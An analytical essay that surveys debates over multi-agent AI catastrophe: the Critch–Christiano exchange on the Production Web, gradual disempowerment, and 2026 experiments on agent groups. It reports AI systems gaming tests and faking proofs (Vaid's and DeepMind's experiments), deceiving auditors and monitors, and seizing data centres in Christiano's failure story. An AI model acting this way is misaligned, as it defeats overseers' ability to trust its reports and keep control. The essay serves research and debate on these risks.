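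Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, and he illustrated the danger of rounding up with a comparison:

1^1,000,000 = 1

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

He had made the same point about small risks adding up in his 2020 ranking. If each decision has an independent 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that a million decisions are all acceptable is practically zero.

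The arithmetic is right, but its importance depends on the consequences of the bad decisions. On these assumptions, the system makes about 100 bad decisions in a million. A company can survive 100 bad purchases, especially if its software detects and corrects them. The errors are disastrous only if one of them is fatal or if they all push in the same direction. In Critch's story they all push in the same direction, because competition favours speed in every compromise. He considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system would correct its own remaining flaws, but doubted that this would work for a wide range of systems.

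Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment but thought this changed little. The systems in the scenario know they could do something much better for their owners, but they don't do it. He concluded that they are very misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that they are misaligned.

One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch had different kinds of check-ins in mind. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the system that needs it is only slightly misaligned to begin with. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is much deeper. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

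Another commenter asked whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, by trapping customers who also own shares, or by destroying a rival that the same investors own. This gives Critch a better mechanism than the missing meetings. If an AI system serves the company as an institution whose goal is a high share price, it can be perfectly loyal and still harm every shareholder. If it serves the shareholders as people, it is misaligned when it harms them. The definition of intent alignment covers both people and institutions, so it allows either reading.

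Christiano also thought the Production Web conflicted with Critch's ranking of November 2020, which had assumed that companies would pay for single-single alignment because they need it to sell their products. In the Production Web, enormously rich companies try to make their systems do what they want, and fail. Christiano thought this could happen, because many customers would be satisfied with a system that seemed to do a good job and passed its audits. He added that few people were working on alignment at the time, that a research field is hard to expand quickly, and that fast AI progress might leave little time to catch up.

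Critch replied that companies release a system once it is reliable enough to give its own users an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of competing systems. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the Production Web story plausible, because the shareholders in it lose everything and so gain no advantage. Christiano had the stronger argument about the story as Critch wrote it. Critch and Christiano left open how much alignment research speeds up deployment, partly because many of the relevant company plans are confidential.

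### What it costs to look after people

Aligned companies could still lose if caring about people were a serious handicap. Christiano thought the handicap was far too small to matter. He imagined an economy in which the average participant saves and invests 99 per cent of its income, while he saves 95 per cent and spends the rest. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

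His estimate was too gloomy for his own argument. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate *s*, then:

final share ÷ starting share = 10,000^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

| Savings rate | Growth in own wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

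People who save 95 per cent of their income lose less than a third of their original share. Those who save half keep only a hundredth of it, even though they become about a hundred times richer. Christiano put the world's actual savings rate at about 25 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the cost.

It also matters whether the cost grows with the economy. If people start by spending half their income on safety and comfort, then keep that amount fixed and invest the rest, their spending soon becomes a tiny part of their income. Once the economy has grown 10,000-fold, they still have about 55 per cent of their original share, compared with 1 per cent if they always spend half. Christiano expected something closer to the fixed cost. He thought a society could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of the wealth it started with.

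The opposite would be true if keeping the Earth habitable became more expensive as industry grew, for example because people had to clean up after 10,000 times as many factories. Christiano considered this possibility and found no version of it plausible. The human fragility argument in ARCHES is about this kind of damage, but it includes no estimate of the cost of preventing it.

He also pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth to low savers than these differences in saving move to high savers. Companies might move to countries with low taxes, but those countries' share of wealth would grow slowly, and a war could transfer wealth much faster. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through war, or through a race to claim resources in space where property rights were insecure. If so, working out which treaties could prevent those conflicts is much more important than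 whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He was worried about the early period, when several powers are developing AI at once and ruthless organizations might quickly outgrow the rest. The same formula applies to anything that slows growth. If check-ins and other safeguards halve a company's growth rate, its share of the economy falls to 1 per cent of its starting level by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. A 4 per cent reduction in the growth rate would leave the company with 69 per cent of its starting share. Neither man estimated how much human oversight would slow a company down, although their disagreement depends heavily on that number.

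### Do rival producers cooperate better than their societies?

Christiano asked what advantage the ruthless organizations would have, if it wasn't misaligned AI. Critch answered with a hypothetical example of two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency and power develops within A, but too gradually to make the leaders of A and B meet and agree on rules. A becomes more productive and begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, and B keeps up by letting a similar one develop. Eventually even the members of the subcultures lose control.

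In this version, the AI systems are aligned with the people who use them, but those people don't care enough about human survival. Single-single alignment does nothing to prevent this. But this version also departs from the Production Web, in which nobody gets what they want.

Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would defeat people who care about others but invest just as carefully. Critch replied that society B's easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy society A's most efficient organizations or buy shares in them. Such organizations would then spread through both societies and cooperate with one another. He relied on Wei Dai's argument that groups with unified values coordinate better than groups with mixed values. In one example, people who produce research and people who use it have different values and lose some of the benefit haggling over access,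 while a group with a single set of values shares the research freely and gets ahead. Critch thought the production-maximizing parts of rival societies might have this advantage over the societies themselves, which disagree about whose culture should win.

Christiano objected that companies in the Production Web do not have a common goal in the sense Dai's argument requires, because each wants profit and influence for itself. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China each have an industry making widgets. American companies that charged Chinese competitors for their methods would drive out those that gave them away. Charging would also best serve the United States. Christiano saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries.

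Critch answered that highly automated companies bargain quickly and creatively, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Economists know that when one monopoly supplies another, each adds its own mark-up, and a lower price between them can raise their combined profits. But selfish parties can make such a deal without shared values, and AI systems working for two governments could make deals too.

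Elsewhere in the exchange Critch gave a more convincing reason, which is that some agreements are easier to reach than others. He expected AI systems to bargain successfully over simple objectives like production, and to fail over complex ones like safeguarding human values. Two companies can write a price and a quantity into a contract and check whether the goods arrive. A contract to protect good relationships between parents and children, Critch's example of something people value for its own sake, is much harder to write. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2019, that machine learning favours goals people can easily measure. Critch's reason explains how deals about production could multiply while deals about restraint fail, but he did not give the concrete example Christiano had asked for. He planned to write a new post to clear up the confusion.

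### Would governments hear about the danger in time?

Shulman argued that a few powerful governments could stop the Production Web, and that aligned AI would tell them when to act. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China had a GDP of more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

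Shulman argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would learn if a catastrophe was about to kill them along with everyone else. Within each country, the advisers would help the government suppress any company whose products tried to overthrow it. Few enough countries would be involved to make a deal between them practical, and they could accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. He thought leaders' motives would resemble those that prevent nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, more than those behind climate policy, where much of the benefit goes to other people. He acknowledged that the argument could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

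Critch asked Shulman how confident he was and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century of a race to the bottom in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until humanity dies out against its will. He saw at most about a 3 per cent chance of a single power taking over the world. Both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harm and governments had begun to pressure the industry.

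Shulman did not give a percentage, but he thought reasonably effective alignment would remove the great majority of the risk. He said the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also noted that a disaster can involve several companies or countries and still be an alignment failure. For example, one competitor might skip alignment work and release a system that outcompetes everyone else's. Critch's 10 per cent counts every race to the bottom, including those that end with misaligned AI, so it can't settle the dispute. A more useful number would be the chance of extinction given that each system serves its owner well.

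A commenter tried to adapt Critch's flash war into a disaster that fits this condition. National leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems are loyal but bad at bargaining. They commit themselves to instant retaliation, tell their leaders, and persuade them that this is the safest policy, which the systems also believe. Something triggers the retaliation, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. Each side also misjudges how far the other is prepared to go, so the AIs keep fighting until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

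Those who shared Shulman's view doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at them. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be able to estimate the chance of war. Bargaining could still break down, but on average the leaders should not be surprised when it did.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see that a system was better than people at many other things and assume it was better at this too. Competition would discourage careful testing, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders might also need research on cooperation between AIs, including realistic simulations and ways to inspect a system's reasoning, before they could tell how good their advisers were. Once a war had begun, they might be afraid to take back control because the pause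 could put them at a disadvantage.

This reply shows that loyal AIs also need to be competent, which Christiano had already accepted. It is weaker as a forecast, because the systems would have to be competent enough to win their leaders' trust yet still misjudge the most important decision they face. Even accurate warnings may not prevent a war. If an adviser correctly reports a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, leaders may accept the risk every time, which leads to about a 50 per cent chance of war within 35 years. Shulman's argument applies best to catastrophes that people can see coming and that nobody gains by risking.

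### Can aligned AIs work out how to cooperate?

Even if the first aligned systems cooperate poorly, they might be able to fix the problem themselves. Kosoy took Critch to be arguing that alignment reduces performance somewhat, so competition pushes each company towards less of it unless the AI systems can make deals to stay at the safer end of this trade-off. On this argument, knowing how to build AIs that can make such deals would prevent a catastrophe, and companies would want to use that knowledge because cooperative AIs gain from the deals they make.

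She thought this had merit, but that people could respond by asking their aligned but uncooperative AIs to design cooperative ones. The AIs would even have a reason to make themselves cooperative if each saw a small chance that the others would do the same. She therefore found it plausible that single-single alignment would be enough, but wanted more research on the question.

The check-in game shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose an AI adopts the rule that it will keep its check-ins if it can verify that its rival follows the same rule, and will otherwise drop them. If the rival drops its check-ins anyway, both companies get 2 points with or without the rule, but if the rival has the same rule, both get 3. If the chance of meeting such a rival is 5 per cent, the rule adds 0.05 points on average, so the AI should adopt it if the burden of doing so is smaller than that. The burden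 could be greater in practice, because a company might have to reveal its software or plans to let rivals verify the rule.

Another commenter was most confused that the automated chief executives in the story stayed silent. Many of them would see the danger independently, the commenter argued. Any one of them could explain it to its board, propose a plan that would leave every company better off, and take it to the others, some of which would already be looking for such a plan.

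Critch answered that better alignment does not automatically make these negotiations succeed, and that in his scenario the boards have already told their systems to move fast. He thought the way to win was a bargain to stop the race, so he wanted researchers to study how such bargaining would work. He also accepted that better alignment and better cooperation would both help at any given date. He mentioned smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as an example of technology changing how people cooperate, though he did not expect them to save the world.

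This answer is strongest on timing. Aligned AIs can only solve the problem if they are good enough at designing agreements before competition has done irreversible damage, and if their owners ask them to. Shulman thought the hardest coordination problems would come even earlier, between people during AI development. He doubted that research on training groups of AI agents to cooperate would help much with those problems, and thought smart aligned systems could do that research later anyway. Christiano thought well-aligned AIs would face much the same coordination problems as people. He preferred work on existing institutions to most of the technical research Critch recommended.

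Another example in the comments suggested that nearly aligned systems could still ruin the world together. In it, two AIs have goals that are 90 per cent human values and 10 per cent control of resources. Their training makes them play Nash equilibria, and the only equilibrium is a ruthless competition that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter who proposed it also saw two problems with it. A system that plans by predicting what people would approve of would not choose that equilibrium, since people would hate the result. And systems too clumsy to avoid a mutual disaster would probably be bad at acquiring resources.

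*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies situations in which several people each delegate to a machine and the machines then interact. It separates two conditions that the debate kept mixing, whether the parties want the same things and how capable they are of getting them, and shows how both affect the people's welfare. In this framework, aligning each machine with its own user does not guarantee a good outcome, because the machines also have to cooperate. This confirms Critch's logical point, but Kosoy could accept it and still expect capable aligned systems to learn to cooperate.

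Speaking to the podcaster Daniel Filan in December 2021, Christiano distinguished near problems from distant ones. He expected AI to speed up history so much that changes that once took centuries would take a few years. If a nuclear war followed, people might blame AI, but to the AI systems it would be one of many coordination problems that had come up over what seemed like generations. He compared the question of blame to asking whether a nuclear war would count as a failure of the Industrial Revolution. He saw such dangers as problems for a future civilization run largely by AIs, and thought people today should concentrate on what they must get right before AI systems can help. Critch's early race to the bottom might happen before then, so the distinction narrows their disagreement but doesn't end it.

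### A competent society that still loses control

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own disaster story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to share it. It resembles the Production Web in many ways, including automated factories that mostly supply other automated factories. But Christiano says explicitly that every machine in his story is misaligned, and none is trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interact.

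Outer alignment fails if a system that scores perfectly on the measure developers use in training would still not do what people want. Inner alignment fails if training produces a system that pursues something other than that measure. Christiano assumed in his story that inner alignment was a surprisingly small problem, and he considered this assumption one of the story's least realistic parts.

In the story, AI systems design factories, manage investments and plan for war. People soon find the plans too complicated to judge, so they judge the results instead. Early systems cheat. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report a profit that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine.

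People respond sensibly. They penalize a system whenever a fraud is later discovered, so the systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as fraud. They audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras where there had been one. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced, new rules and surveillance make the owners pay for the damage, and the attacks stop. People are healthier, richer and happier by every measure they have.

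In this scenario, machines build the sensors, run the surveillance and enforce the treaties, and all of them aim to ensure that nobody reports a problem. People train watchdog systems to warn them of hidden dangers, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and eventually people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. In the end the machines seize the data centres, stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere, and give themselves permanently good reports, which fully satisfies their aim.

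The story responds to the hope that institutions and constant vigilance could keep slightly misaligned systems safe. In the story, vigilance works for years and then fails, because people can improve a sensor only if they understand what it might miss, and they understand less and less. Christiano thought real society would probably be less competent than this. AI would commit fraud everywhere, and the means of correcting it would break down much earlier. He also said that the story's outcome was worse, and its alignment problem somewhat harder, than he actually expected.

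Competition also plays a large part in the story. For a long time people still understand enough to shut the machines down, and many are frightened, but no country does so alone because its AI systems can show it convincing forecasts that it will become militarily irrelevant if China or the United States carries on. Christiano set the story in a world that goes from noticeably strange to completely transformed in about three years. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

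In the interview with Filan, he said that by default he pictured a world that "will gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that never lead to anything, and who can't find out why or whom to hold responsible. He estimated that failure to align AI made the expected future 10 to 20 per cent worse, after allowing for the chance that people succeed.

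### One disaster with two necessary causes

Rohin Shah summarized the two stories together in his newsletter. He found both plausible and thought they described much the same disaster, with Critch emphasizing the failure of coordination and Christiano the failure of intent alignment. Shah thought each story depended on both failures, so neither would seem very plausible if people solved either problem or made it much less severe. Critch agreed.

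If Shah is right, asking which failure is the real cause doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment fails badly, and a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails too. The risk of disaster is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, and halving either probability reduces it to 10 per cent. It is therefore better to work on whichever probability researchers can reduce with less effort. Critch's wider position adds a second route to disaster, in which alignment succeeds but a failure of coordination is enough to kill people. His story of the two cultures and the flash war with loyal advisers are attempts to describe that route. His real disagreement with Shulman was about how probable it is.

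Shah guessed that another technical researcher would do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought it mattered more which subject the researcher found more interesting. Critch welcomed the second point enthusiastically and wondered whether he should start asking for people to work on both.

Specialists as a group were no closer to agreement. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, along with some independent researchers, which catastrophes they thought most likely. They received 75 replies (56 per cent) and published a shortened version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, those in both parts of Christiano's 2019 essay, war, and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which were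 most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates.

Earlier surveys had mainly asked how likely a catastrophe was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance at around 20 per cent, and ordinary technical researchers at around 7 per cent. People who thought the subject silly may not have replied. Clarke and his colleagues partly avoided this problem by surveying only specialists, but people who choose to work on AI risk are hardly a neutral sample.

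The survey's scenarios also overlapped. A war between automated armies could fall under war or under the second part of Christiano's essay, so the answers partly reflect how each respondent drew the boundaries. The survey counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about AI could have prevented it, which covers using too little AI as well as too much. Clarke and his colleagues advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. They collected the answers in August 2020, seven months before Critch published the Production Web, so the survey can't show whether his argument with Christiano changed anyone's mind.

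## Testing the critiques after 2021: gradual disempowerment, groups of AI agents and developer races

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano told Critch he was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended. Critch answered that this scepticism was a major reason to expect existential-risk researchers to keep neglecting multi/multi problems (those with many owners and many AI systems) for at least another three to five years. His forecast therefore runs to between spring 2024 and spring 2026.

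Critch was mostly right about the first few years. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports the kind of research Dafoe and his colleagues had proposed, began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment. But only a few people connected competition between AI systems with human extinction, and Critch himself co-wrote one of the main papers of 2023. Research on the subject grew in 2025, when two teams published long reports within weeks of each other. By 2026 researchers were running experiments on thousands of AI agents.

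Some signs of neglect remain. Jan Kulveit, who led one of the 2025 reports, wrote in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that his research group had cut its experiments on bargaining between AIs to almost nothing because it couldn't find funding. Developers also do little testing of groups of AI agents. According to Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the only multi-agent tests in the safety reports that accompany new models are a simulated vending-machine business and some basic tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5. The evidence suggests that the subject is less neglected than in 2021 but still gets much less research than single models do, though it doesn't measure the field as a whole.

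In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell wrote *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. It reworks the ARCHES list of ways to deploy a deadly system and also covers large harms short of extinction. *TASRA* sorts risks by who is accountable. In the first type, so many people contribute to a technology that nobody is uniquely responsible, as in the Production Web. In the other types, an identifiable group builds AI that has a bigger effect than the group expected, has a worse effect than it expected, does harm that the group knows about and tolerates, or serves as a weapon for criminals or for states.

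The taxonomy's other example of the first type is more modest and easier to believe than the Production Web. In it, employers buy forecasts, based on public information, of whether an applicant is likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them turn to crime, which makes the forecasts look accurate. The taxonomy helps people notice such cases but doesn't predict how often they will occur.

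### Selection in the marketplace

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicted that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, by which he meant that they will have no motive to cooperate with people. Natural selection requires variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expected AI to meet all three conditions because companies will give their agents different goals and limits, developers will copy designs that work, and the most useful agents will get the most copies.

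Hendrycks imagined one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so over time it will tend to do better. Meanwhile, people check the agents less. An agent that has gone months without needing correction gets a vaguer task, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. Biological evolution usually takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, but he thought a generation of AI might eventually last only minutes.

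In 2019, Christiano had described selection mostly as something that happens while developers train a system. Hendrycks applied it to finished products competing for customers. In that case one careful developer is not enough, because less careful ones can build agents that outcompete the careful developer's. His paper also includes an optimistic story in which a single trustworthy laboratory finds the key algorithm and dominates the market as Google dominates search, though he considered this highly improbable. The hopeful case is thus still a single good power, as it was for some of the unipolar writers.

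Hendrycks's argument is weakest in describing the selection of AI agents as "natural". Farmers have bred dogs and cattle for tameness for thousands of years, and customers and regulators can also reward the traits they like. In Gray Swan's tests, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than most of their rivals, and these companies are among the market leaders, so competition has not simply favoured the agents that cheat most. But people can select only for traits they can observe. An agent that only tries to avoid getting caught will look like a law-abiding one until somebody catches it, so Hendrycks's argument is stronger when agents' behaviour is harder to check.

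Hendrycks suggested giving agents better goals, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. His argument still depends on AI systems turning against people's interests, so it does not cover what happens if they all remain loyal.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues addressed that question in their January 2025 report, *Gradual Disempowerment*. One of the four, David Krueger, had written ARCHES with Critch. A version of their argument, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

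"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by asking why large institutions serve people at all. Votes, laws and shopping choices are part of the reason, but institutions have also needed people to do their work and thinking. A company needs staff and customers, and a government that ruins its citizens loses taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to look after people. The paper follows this change through three systems.

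- **The economy.** Companies replace workers with AI, and wages fall as a share of all income. People then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
- **Culture.** AI systems produce more of the news, stories and music, and become people's companions. In the past, a way of life that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to disappear along with them. If machines do the work and spread the ideas, this limit no longer applies.
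- **The state.** A government that gets its revenue from AI companies doesn't need its citizens' labour, and so has less reason to represent them. Some governments that live on oil revenue are already in a similar position. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the need for human ones, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules. A culture that admires automation makes those rules popular, and a state that depends on the companies' taxes is reluctant to restrain them. Any voters who still want to resist may struggle to organize if AI shapes what they read and whom they trust.

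The ARCHES story about an economy that stops needing people didn't explain why governments couldn't simply stop the companies. Kulveit and colleagues filled this gap by arguing, in effect, that votes, taxes and armies also depend on human labour. Their other main addition was culture, which hardly appears in the Production Web.

In their scenario, nobody needs to seize power, and no AI system needs to aim for it. People lose some influence each year until they can't get it back. Because people need a lot of resources to live well, the authors thought this could plausibly lead to extinction. They wrote that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

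The historical premise is only partly right. Norway found its oil after it had become a democracy, and its government has kept serving its citizens while collecting enormous oil revenues. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work but have considerable political influence. Institutions can therefore serve people whose labour they don't need, at least if those people already have secure rights. But Norway still needs workers, and pensioners live among people of working age who expect to retire. No country has had a population whose labour was worth almost nothing, so these cases can't show how long people's rights would last under those conditions.

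Other researchers have since looked for early signs of disempowerment among people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, their values or their actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training models on user approval could make the problem worse. The study links this to Kulveit's scenario, suggesting that people will first lose their places to teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later to AI working alone. It measures the influence of chatbots on individuals, which could be harmless to society or could lead to much larger effects.

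*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and stable trade. A society in which most people had lost their incomes might not keep all of these running, and a long interruption would give people time to recover.

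### Would honest AI advisers stop the drift?

Some readers thought *Gradual Disempowerment* returned to the argument of 2021, and one cited Kosoy's and Christiano's replies to Critch. Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied the principal-agent problem with Carlier, gave the fullest answer. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

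He took the three systems in turn. He argued that people will stop earning wages but will own the companies, and that aligned AI can invest for them as well as anybody. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments can tax whatever is left. He expected that people with money will then decide which culture sells. Some will fall for manipulative content, but others will see them do badly and copy people who are flourishing.

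In his main argument, which concerned the state, Davidson said that a few dozen people run the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If alignment works, truthful, superintelligent assistants can warn these people that they are about to lose everything. They have every reason to prevent it, and cooperation is easier because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson could not see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the laboratories would end up powerless. He guessed that a world in which alignment succeeds and every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

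He also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. If they made progress, they would improve their successors. If they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Kulveit answered that companies and states will have AI assistants too. As an illustration, he supposed that people currently hold 60 per cent of the power to act in the world, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If all of them get AI representatives, those of the companies and states will be more powerful because they can pay for more computing. At present, a person in a dispute with a large company faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them, but a cheap personal assistant is unlikely to outwit the best system a company can buy.

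Some made-up multipliers illustrate how this could change Kulveit's figures. If personal assistants double what people can do, while companies and states become ten times as effective, the 60, 20 and 20 become 120, 200 and 200. People's share falls from 60 per cent to 23 per cent, even though they can do twice as much as before.

Companies can also coordinate better, because all the AI systems in one company can share plans and work for the same goal, while millions of personal assistants would serve people who disagree with one another. Kulveit thought personal assistants were worth having, but that people would also need a state whose purpose was to keep its citizens powerful.

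This explains how most people could lose influence, but not why the leaders would lose theirs too. In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit argued that heads of large organizations often serve the organization more than they control it. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how it spends them. An AI system loyal to a government as an institution could likewise leave its ministers with only a formal role. Another commenter objected that the history of monarchy is closer to a series of takeovers than to gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed, his son James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to others.

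Kulveit gave a better example for culture. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many of them poor, influence right-wing political debate in the United States, and he thought they even affected Elon Musk's opinions. So wealth does not guarantee control over one's own preferences. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, though an owner who only wants clicks may not care how the content affects readers.

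For another of the report's authors, much of the dispute depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everybody becomes more intelligent together. Smarter diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also find new ways to make threats, or reject a power-sharing deal because they could foresee how it would eventually weaken their side.

One commenter pointed out that people have conflicting wishes, which makes it hard to say what an honest adviser should do. Someone may want to survive but also want to avoid thinking about unpleasant subjects. An assistant that respects the second wish is following its owner's preferences, even if the owner dies as a result. If it insists on telling the truth, it does so because its developers decided that some wishes matter more than others, and customers may prefer a competitor's product. In 2021 Christiano had treated a disastrous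 outcome for the owner as good evidence of misalignment, but this example suggests that it isn't always.

Davidson used a similar idea when he tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. In this scenario, people choose assistants that play down the risks, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. A minority pays attention to the truth but is less enthusiastic about using AI, so its share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

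Kulveit has the stronger argument about whether most people would lose power, but Davidson has the stronger one about whether everyone would, because he identifies people who could stop the process and explains why they would want to. If both are right, a competitive world could end with power in very few hands, as in the older unipolar picture, without anyone having planned it.

### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

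The month after *Gradual Disempowerment*, Lewis Hammond and many colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. One of them was Jesse Clifton, who had written the 2019 agenda on cooperation failures. The group divided failures into *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; *conflict*, where agents want different things; and *collusion*, where agents cooperate against somebody else. Clifton and Dafoe had written mostly about the first two, though Dafoe had warned about the third. Hammond and colleagues also described conditions that make failures more likely, such as selection pressures, agents that can't make credible commitments, and networks that carry a mistake from one agent to the next. They warned that groups of agents could develop, in a phrase Anderson quotes, "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

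Vaid tested a simple version of this warning in 2026, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. He preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the results. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

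Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, 68 per cent still copied it, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one went on to cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one already recorded as accepted.

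Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

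Two of Vaid's comparisons count against reading these results as proof that good agents make bad groups. In one, he added a single sentence telling agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 out of 68, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when he removed the sentence and left the record empty. Much of the effect therefore comes from a hint about what the system will reward, which also affects agents working alone. In the other, he replaced the model with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

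The experiments thus show that a group can bring out weak alignment in a model. A model that looks fairly safe alone cheats almost every time beside a successful cheat, so testing it alone gives false reassurance. But a better model in the same position did not cheat, which means the process is not agent-agnostic in Critch's sense. Rohin Shah had made much the same point about the disaster stories of 2021, saying that each needed both a failure of alignment and a failure between agents. The ranking of models may not last. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

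The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents worked on mathematical problems. Software checked their proofs, and a shared library automatically stored every proof that passed. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. It saved the trick as a breakthrough. Other agents found the false proofs when they searched the library for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

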